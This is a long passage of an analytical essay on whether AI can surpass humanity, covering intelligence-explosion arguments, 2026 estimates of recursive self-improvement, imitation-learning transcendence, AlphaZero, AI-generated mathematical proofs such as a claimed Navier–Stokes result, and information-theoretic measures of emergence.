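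The table counts generations rather than years. A separate argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, concerns time. If designers run on the computers they are improving and need two years to double the computers' speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole infinite series takes four years. Bostrom describes a scenario that combines both kinds of feedback, in which a "seed AI" improves itself in ever faster cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop any such process short of infinity, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

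A self-improvement loop that dies out could still carry machines past people. If the best human stood 15 points above the first machine in the series, an r of 0.5 would be enough. Machines could therefore surpass people without an intelligence explosion, though leaving human intelligence "far behind", as Good pictured, might require one.

Chalmers expects r to be high, at least on an intuitive scale of intelligence. He points out that a modest difference in ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. But this comparison overstates the effect of individual ability, because Turing also had the mathematics of his time to work with. Evidence from whole industries points the other way. From farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, according to work by the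 economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Ideas get harder to find, so past discoveries alone do not keep progress accelerating. For feedback in AI to sustain itself, the machines' contribution to research has to offset this growing difficulty.

### Measuring the feedback in 2026

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. In 2025, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote that nobody had yet observed an AI capable of improving itself autonomously. Companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

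The share of the work that Claude does is also different from how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed list of tasks instantly, and the rest took as long as before, the whole list would take 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study from mid-September, come closer to estimating r itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and the computing power used for training. Whether it does depends on three quantities multiplied together:

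- How much better algorithms become for each proportional increase in research effort. They set this at 1, since both have been roughly tripling each year.
- How much more research gets done when models become one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- How many points the index rises for each proportional gain in algorithms. Their value of 6.5 means that making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points.

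The product has to exceed 1, so with these values one extra point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Engineers Anthropic surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing that model's tests, reported being four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an r of about 0.6. At that value, a first gain of 10 points would eventually grow to 25 and stop.

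The 9 per cent figure may well be too high. It rests on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would lower the figure to about 4 per cent a point. Engineering is also only part of research, which needs computing power for experiments too.

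The loop may also be stronger than this. An average since February 2025 obscures any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it. Their conclusion that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable reading of poor data, but using the tenfold estimate would reverse it.

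Even if AI self-improvement began to accelerate, it could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one, the total would fall only by half, and further progress would have to come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Other bottlenecks include data, human judgement about what to try, and computing power. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments, which would still need computing power even if the researchers were cleverer. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, so a sudden leap in algorithms might have to wait for new data centres. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to the model the delay before a more capable system makes the next round of research more productive. A long delay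 would give people more time to respond, even if the feedback were strong.

The improvement might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at the kind of programming that improves AI, where a computer can check the results, without getting much better at diplomacy or running a hospital. Chalmers raised this possibility in 2010. He replaced "intelligence" with some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and pointed out that the capacities people care about would explode only if they rose along with it. He suspected that enough of them would. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might happen to find a learning method that quickly made it broader.

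Forecasts of acceleration vary widely. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave an 8 per cent chance. In May 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

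Chalmers thought the likeliest obstacle was that people or machines would decide not to keep building more intelligent machines. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Local opposition can still slow the research down. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Sutton's claim that researchers will not stop at the human level is therefore partly a forecast about politics, and it relies on his premise that humanity has no common will.

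### Intelligence outside the brain

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the whole picture of a mind improving itself is mistaken. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which most human intelligence lies in civilisation and "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". Improving one brain, or one machine, would leave that bottleneck in place. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected intelligence to keep growing along with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace. Linear growth corresponds to r = 1 in the series.

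The history of technology gives him some support. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from techne, their term for the ability to solve problems using aids such as tools. A person born today has much the same brain as a medieval peasant but can cross an ocean in an afternoon because of what other people have built.

Chollet also argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He wrote that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is specialized for being an octopus.

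In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the no free lunch theorem averages over universes without any patterns, whereas ours is full of them. A method that always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of landing heads works only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, soon does almost as well on such a coin and also works on coins with any other bias. A person does better still, since she would notice a coin that alternated between heads and tails. Some methods are therefore more general than others in our world, just as human intelligence, which has let people walk on the Moon, is more general than an octopus's.

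Yudkowsky's main example on civilisation was the board game Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, started with none of it and reached a vastly superhuman level in three days by playing against itself. He added that civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". He saw no reason to stress the individual mind either, because a hundred AI agents that pursue a goal coherently have the same effect on the rest of the world as one.

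The reply to "no free lunch" seems decisive, but Go is a weak answer to the point about bottlenecks. A computer can play millions of games of Go in three days because the rules are known exactly and the winner is never in doubt, but it cannot run millions of drug trials in that time. Chollet's view is better as an argument about pace than for a ceiling, because AI can also use civilisation's knowledge. Language models have already absorbed a large part of what civilisation has written down, and AI agents use many of the same tools as people.

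### Two tests that AI has nearly exhausted

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose tests are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 places the system in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's flagship.

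The same model also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software around a model. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. Changing the harness added 37 points, which fits Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on more than the brain. But a software change removed that bottleneck, and AI systems can already help write software.

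FrontierMath Tier 4 contains very hard problems set by professional mathematicians. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, and it then completed the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43, but corrections of that size cannot explain most of the rise.

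Neither test can show how far above humans a machine might go. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, and the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had already worked out the answers, so a perfect score shows that a system can do certain things some people can do. No single person is likely to match GPT-6 Astra across all the branches of mathematics in Tier 4, so AI has probably surpassed every individual on that test, but it has not surpassed the pooled work of the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

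### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no higher kind of mind for machines to reach. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". He builds on the fact that any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, he argues, a mind that can create and criticise explanations, as people can and other animals cannot, can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Other minds could be faster or have more memory, but they could not understand something that people never could. If he is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible.

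Universality guarantees little about what a mind will find within a lifetime, because it concerns what the mind could eventually do. Two chess programs can run on the same laptop, with the same speed and memory, and one can beat the other every time because it searches better. Deutsch could answer that people can learn better methods, as they learn algebra. He and Bostrom disagree about whether people could learn every method that a machine might use and still count as understanding the result. A person could check a billion-line proof one line at a time, but she probably wouldn't understand it at the end.

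A machine may need only more speed and memory to surpass humans. Someone who performed one step of a calculation every second, without sleeping, would take almost 32 years to complete a billion steps, while an ordinary processor would take about a second. If a machine could do a century of an institute's research in a week, the institute's staff would gain little from knowing that they could have understood each result given enough time. Deutsch would add that people can extend their own speed and memory with technology. That would lead to the augmented humans whom Sutton counts among the possible successors.

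Deutsch's view removes Vinge's doubt about speed. On Deutsch's account, a humanlike mind running a million times faster would keep producing new explanations, because people can create them. A faster dog would gain no human insight because it lacks that ability.

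## How a model trained on people can outperform every one of them

Developers first train a language model to predict what people wrote. A chatbot built on such a model can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky about equally well, which hardly anybody can do. This is surprising because an imitator ought to be no better than the people it imitates, just as a perfect forger of a mediocre painter would produce mediocre paintings. If imitation had this limit, language models could surpass people only by learning from something other than human writing.

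A language model imitates a crowd, so the comparison with the forger fails. The members of a crowd know different things and make different mistakes, and some ways of drawing on all of them give better answers than any one member would.

### The average and the vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. They call anyone who supplies training data an expert, however bad they are. Suppose there are k experts, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward of answering according to f. A trained model f̂ achieves transcendence if it scores higher than the best expert:

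R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Plain imitation never achieves this. Assume that the model has unlimited data and that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The best possible imitation then reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, and its reward is the average of their rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Answering in this way amounts to picking an expert at random for each question and repeating what that expert would say. The expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot exceed the best expert's score.

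But developers can change how strongly a model favours likely answers by adjusting a setting called temperature, written τ. Language models usually apply it by raising each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, and close to 0 it almost always gives the likeliest answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can transcend at low temperatures exactly when always giving the likeliest answer would beat the best expert. Since the learned probabilities are an average over experts, the likeliest answer is the one with the most support among them, so a low temperature works as a majority vote.

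Suppose three experts take a test with four options per question. Each knows the answers to a different third of the questions and guesses on the rest, so each scores 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50 per cent. On any question, one expert is certain to give the right answer and the other two each give it a quarter of the time. The average probability of the right answer is therefore (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2, and each wrong option gets 1/6. Lowering the temperature widens that lead:

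| Temperature | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 96% |
| approaching 0 | 100% |

The vote works here because wrong guesses are spread over three options while right answers all fall on one. If the two experts who don't know an answer share a misconception and both choose the same wrong option, that option has a probability of 2/3. Each expert then scores 33 per cent, and a model that always gives the most likely answer scores zero, which is worse than guessing.

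If each of the two ignorant experts holds the misconception with probability s and otherwise guesses, the right answer wins the vote as long as s is below one half, so the vote is perfect at 49 per cent and gets everything wrong at 51 per cent. A model that imitates people in this way is therefore good at removing mistakes particular to individuals but very bad at removing those that many people share.

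### Better chess from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They took human games from the website Lichess, removed every game involving players above a chosen rating, and trained small language models to predict the next move from the written record of the game so far. They did not show the models a board or give them the rules. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of difficulty.

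At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' moves were too alike. They found that moves in common positions varied less as a dataset's rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, which a vote can remove, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way.

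The improvement came mostly from a few moments in each game. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That makes sense because a single terrible move can lose an amateur a chess game, even after forty reasonable ones.

These were modest players, and the best models were slightly weaker than Stockfish at its easiest setting. The experiment is good evidence that a model can outplay everyone it imitates, but it gives no reason to expect a model trained on grandmasters to beat them by the same margin. Zhang and colleagues warn against citing their work as evidence of superintelligence, because removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

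### Choosing the right expert, and combining several

People who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so voting can't be the whole explanation for what chatbots know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can transcend its sources. Denoising is voting, selection means relying on the people who know about the question, and generalization means combining what different people know to answer a question none of them could.

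They tested all three with a network of invented facts, so the answers could not have appeared in a model's earlier training. They kept the structure of real data from Wikidata, a public database of facts, but replaced its people and places with fictional ones. Simulated experts, each with their own true and false beliefs about this fictional world, wrote paragraphs to train the models.

To test denoising, each expert was given a random subset of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. With 100 experts who each had 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. At a temperature of 1, it scored close to the experts' level, as the proof predicts.

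To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert more knowledge of some clusters than others. They also varied how closely experts kept to subjects they knew. When there were enough experts and they mostly kept to those subjects, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

Selection can produce the right answer where voting failed in the three-expert test. Suppose the person who knows the answer writes 60 per cent of the text on the question, and the two who share a misconception write 20 per cent each. The right answer is then the most likely one, so the model scores 100 per cent at low temperature. Even at a temperature of 1 it scores 60 per cent, against 33 per cent for each expert. This does not contradict the proof that plain imitation cannot transcend, because that proof assumes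 everyone is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than plumbers do, which helps a model trained on the internet. But cranks also write a great deal about their own subjects, and selection works only if the people who know more about a subject also write more about it.

Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows where a singer was born, and another knows who that town's mayor is. Neither can name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions in which both facts belonged to one expert's field. They then asked two-step questions that crossed fields, so that no expert knew the answer. The model got 34 per cent right, compared with about 20 per cent for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common person or place of the right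 type. Training on varied phrasings of the single facts raised this to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate step before answering raised it to over 60 per cent, though the researchers point out that this turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

All three kinds of transcendence beat the best single person, but they compare differently with the pool of everyone's separate knowledge. In the denoising experiment, at least one of the 100 experts was right about practically every fact, so the pool covered nearly everything and the model, at 80-odd per cent, fell short of it. The pool's score is generous, because it leaves out the work of deciding which expert to believe, which the model does. Selection comes close to matching the pool, and generalization beats it because the pool contains no answers to questions that cross fields.

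An organised group would still have done better than the model. The experts in the generalization experiment made no errors within their own fields. If the one who knew the singer's birthplace had talked to the one who knew that town's mayor, they could have answered the question every time. The model answered correctly a little over 60 per cent of the time at best. These experiments don't show an imitator outperforming people who collaborate, let alone a civilisation that also runs experiments and builds things. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model learns to do something that wasn't in anyone's data, even in pieces.

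### Models as cultural technologies

If a model's abilities come from combining what people know, comparing it with a person may be a mistake. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They think people should stop treating large models as intelligent agents and see them as a new way to use information that other people have gathered. They group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The price of wheat condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about its supply into one number, but no one considers the price intelligent. In their view, a language model similarly condenses a vast body of writing into a form that people can consult.

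This view fits denoising and selection very well. A model that gives the most likely answer does for text roughly what an opinion poll does for opinions, and one can get more answers from a library with an excellent catalogue than from any of its readers. It is also close to Chollet's view that most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in brains. If this view is right, saying that a model could surpass humanity is as confused as saying that the printing press could.

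One reply is that the comparison with print fails when a model uses the information it contains. A library holds the book about the singer and the book about the town, but a reader has to combine their information. In the generalization experiment, the model combined information itself, though badly. Unlike a library, current systems also take actions and receive rewards for checkable results.

Another reply is that people owe their abilities to culture too. Patel made this argument to Sutton, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it is safe to eat, and no one could work them all out alone. People copy their elders and make small changes, which add up over many generations. Sutton accepted this account of how such skills spread, but called it a small thing on top of the trial and error that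 people share with squirrels. If Henrich is right, a hunter's abilities also come largely from what other people learned, and he is still an agent, so depending on human culture can't disqualify a model from being one.

Farrell and colleagues have the stronger argument about a model that only predicts text in response to questions, but their case gets weaker the more a system learns from the results of its own actions. Calling a system a cultural technology also doesn't limit how capable it can be. Markets already coordinate more work than any person could plan, and an AI system of the same kind might surpass people at most of what they do.

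### Learning without human examples

The failed vote shows the deeper problem with imitation. If most people believe the same false thing, the training data gives a model no sign that they are wrong. Sutton made a similar complaint when he told Patel that a language model has no "ground truth", meaning nothing to check its output against except what people would have written. He says intelligence should work on an endless stream of sensations, actions and rewards. An agent's knowledge would then be predictions about that stream, such as what will follow a certain action, and it could test each prediction by waiting to see what happens.

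The classic demonstration comes from board games. In 2017 Google DeepMind extended AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to explore promising lines of play, and usually finds better moves than the ones the network initially rated highest. The program plays against itself using this search. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the results of the games. The improved network makes the search better, and the cycle repeats.

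AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018). Stockfish was already far better than any human player, so AlphaZero had surpassed every person, and everything people had written about chess, without copying any human games. Zhang and colleagues' chess models, which learned only from human games, levelled off at the standard of a fair amateur. They were also far smaller and cost far less to train, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods, but only AlphaZero could discover that a popular move was bad.

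David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Sutton generalised the lesson in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that imitation can make an AI competent at many things but not superhuman across the board. They want agents that learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on measured results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. They distrust human ratings because an agent that learns to please a rater will never discover a plan that the rater undervalues.

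One of their examples, AlphaProof, first learned from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs, and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its use of human work is closer to Patel's position than to Sutton's. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, good enough to get some answers right, and that experience can then improve it. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has "always turned out to be bad" in the history of AI, because researchers get attached to it and lose to methods that make better use of computing power. He was willing to make an exception for mathematics, saying that finding a proof is a matter of computation, whereas how the physical world behaves has to be learned.

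### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for an AI that has gone beyond what all its human sources knew. Unlike the FrontierMath problems, an open problem has no known answer, so neither voting nor selection can supply a solution.

The problem has to be truly open, though. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the long list the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The model had found existing papers that solved them, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's work was useful and impressive, but it was selection from solutions people had already published.

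In 2026, an agent that writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, settled nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. In May, an OpenAI model went against received opinion by disproving a conjecture Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows faster than he had thought possible. Nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, examined the proof and wrote a 19-page companion to it, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

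In September OpenAI announced a much bigger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an unreleased model's proof that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations give infinite values, within a finite time. The prize rules divide the problem into four versions, and OpenAI claims to have solved the two that amount to a disproof, in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

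Many AI agents working together produced this proof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the run grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once, and that they exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. If 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years, which is as much as a mathematics department of 44 people would put in over a decade.

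It is also unclear how much of the work the model did independently. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's programming assistant. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions, which contained their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If the drafts did contribute, the proof would be partly a generalization from the work of two living experts, which is still remarkable but less independent of people than the announcement suggested.

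On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant, which took the equivalent of three hours of computing each, on average, on its most expensive chatbot service, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because of that selection and because one family may cover several problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this claim as unverified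 until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### How much of the mathematics anyone has checked

About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That title gives 719 rather than 722 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised another fourteen. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with catching the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

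Few independent mathematicians have had time to check much. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them.

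A Lean proof is strong evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. It does not show that the result is new or important, and it may not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but mathematicians can't yet rely on the 165-page written proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

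OpenAI has since claimed another Millennium Prize result, a proof that the theory behind much of particle physics exists as consistent mathematics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists judges whether it is convincing. Until others can read the proof, this claim deserves much less weight than the Navier–Stokes result.

If Sutherland is right and most of the published proofs hold up, AI has proved results that mathematicians had not, even with their pooled work and the help of journals, seminars and universities. No experiment on transcendence showed anything like that. The comparison somewhat favours AI, because many open problems are open for lack of attention. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed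 them itself. But Navier–Stokes had not lacked attention, since generations of very good mathematicians had worked on it.

Mathematicians use one another's proofs to settle questions and to learn methods for the next problem, but some of these manuscripts are not yet much use for learning methods. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Other AI agents might find such papers easier to build on, and the field could then advance without people understanding it. For now, people have to decide which results are worth building on.

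## When a whole is more than the sum of its parts

As many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The claim that together they were more than the sum of their parts could mean several things, including that the group carried information no single agent had, or that it performed better than one agent could alone. A group can carry information that none of its members has and still do worse than one member working alone.

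### From Aristotle to emergence

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle wrote that a whole that isn't a mere heap is something besides its parts. This is weaker than the claim usually credited to him, that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. His example was the syllable "ba", which is something besides the letters b and a because the letters still exist when separated and the syllable doesn't.

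The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its best-known modern form in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. New regularities appear at each scale and need their own concepts, so he did not regard psychology as applied biology or biology as applied chemistry.

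Philosophers call such regularities emergent, and Chalmers distinguishes weak from strong emergence. A traffic jam is weakly emergent when it travels backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. This would surprise someone who had studied only single cars, but a simulation of ordinary drivers reproduces it. Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent property, even from complete knowledge of the parts, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. The claim that a group of AI systems could outdo humanity requires only weak emergence.

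AI researchers also call an ability "emergent" when it seems to appear suddenly in larger models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023) that this suddenness can come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that improves from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy on each digit goes from 11 to 60 per cent on whole answers. Whether or not the jump is real, "emergent" here describes how ability changes with model size, not how a whole relates to its parts.

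### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to replace loose talk of emergence with measurement. They use partial information decomposition, which divides the information a system's parts carry about an outcome into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one part. Redundant information is available from each of several parts. Synergistic information is available from several parts together but from none of them alone.

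The unit is the bit, which is what one learns from the result of a fair coin toss. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, with I(X₁;Y) standing for the number of bits that X₁ alone gives about Y:

I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Two fair coins are tossed, and the question is whether they land differently. Someone who sees only one coin still has an even chance of guessing right, so each coin alone gives 0 bits of information about the answer. Seeing both coins settles it, which gives 1 bit. The redundant and unique terms must therefore all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

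Now suppose someone places both coins heads up if the answer to a question is yes, and tails up if it is no, with both answers equally likely. Either coin alone gives the full bit, so all the information is redundant.

Most cases are harder, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Somebody has to add a rule, and a common one sets redundancy equal to whichever is smaller, I(X₁;Y) or I(X₂;Y). It gives these results, in bits:

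| Outcome | Either coin alone | Both coins | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the coins differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An answer that both coins copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether both coins are heads | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The full result of both tosses | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is wrong. Two separate tosses have nothing in common, so each coin's bit ought to count as unique, but the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that it can find redundancy between unrelated parts. They also apply a different rule to the case where both coins are heads, based on how much one could reveal about the outcome while keeping each coin secret. This gives 0.31 bits of synergy instead of 0.50. Some properties theorists want from such a rule contradict one another, so a figure for synergy means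 little unless the researcher says which rule produced it.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a part. A single language model contains many attention heads, components that select which earlier words should influence the next one. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that heads in a model's middle layers behave synergistically, while those in the early and late layers are mostly redundant. Disabling the synergistic heads disproportionately reduced performance on complex tasks. So a single AI agent already has synergy among its parts, and finding synergy in a group of agents doesn't by itself show that the group surpasses an individual agent.

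### A test for emergence, and how it misleads

With more than about five parts, the full decomposition becomes too large to compute. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend a simpler test for bigger systems. It takes some feature V of the whole, such as a team's total error, and asks whether its present value predicts its future better than the parts do separately:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later)

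A score above zero is meant to indicate synergy. But the score subtracts the same information once for every part that carries it. If ten agents always cast the same yes-or-no vote, and each vote determines the next, the group's vote gives one bit of information about the next vote, and so does each agent's. The score is 1 − 10 = −9. A group with this much redundancy would still score below zero even if it also had a good deal of synergy, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

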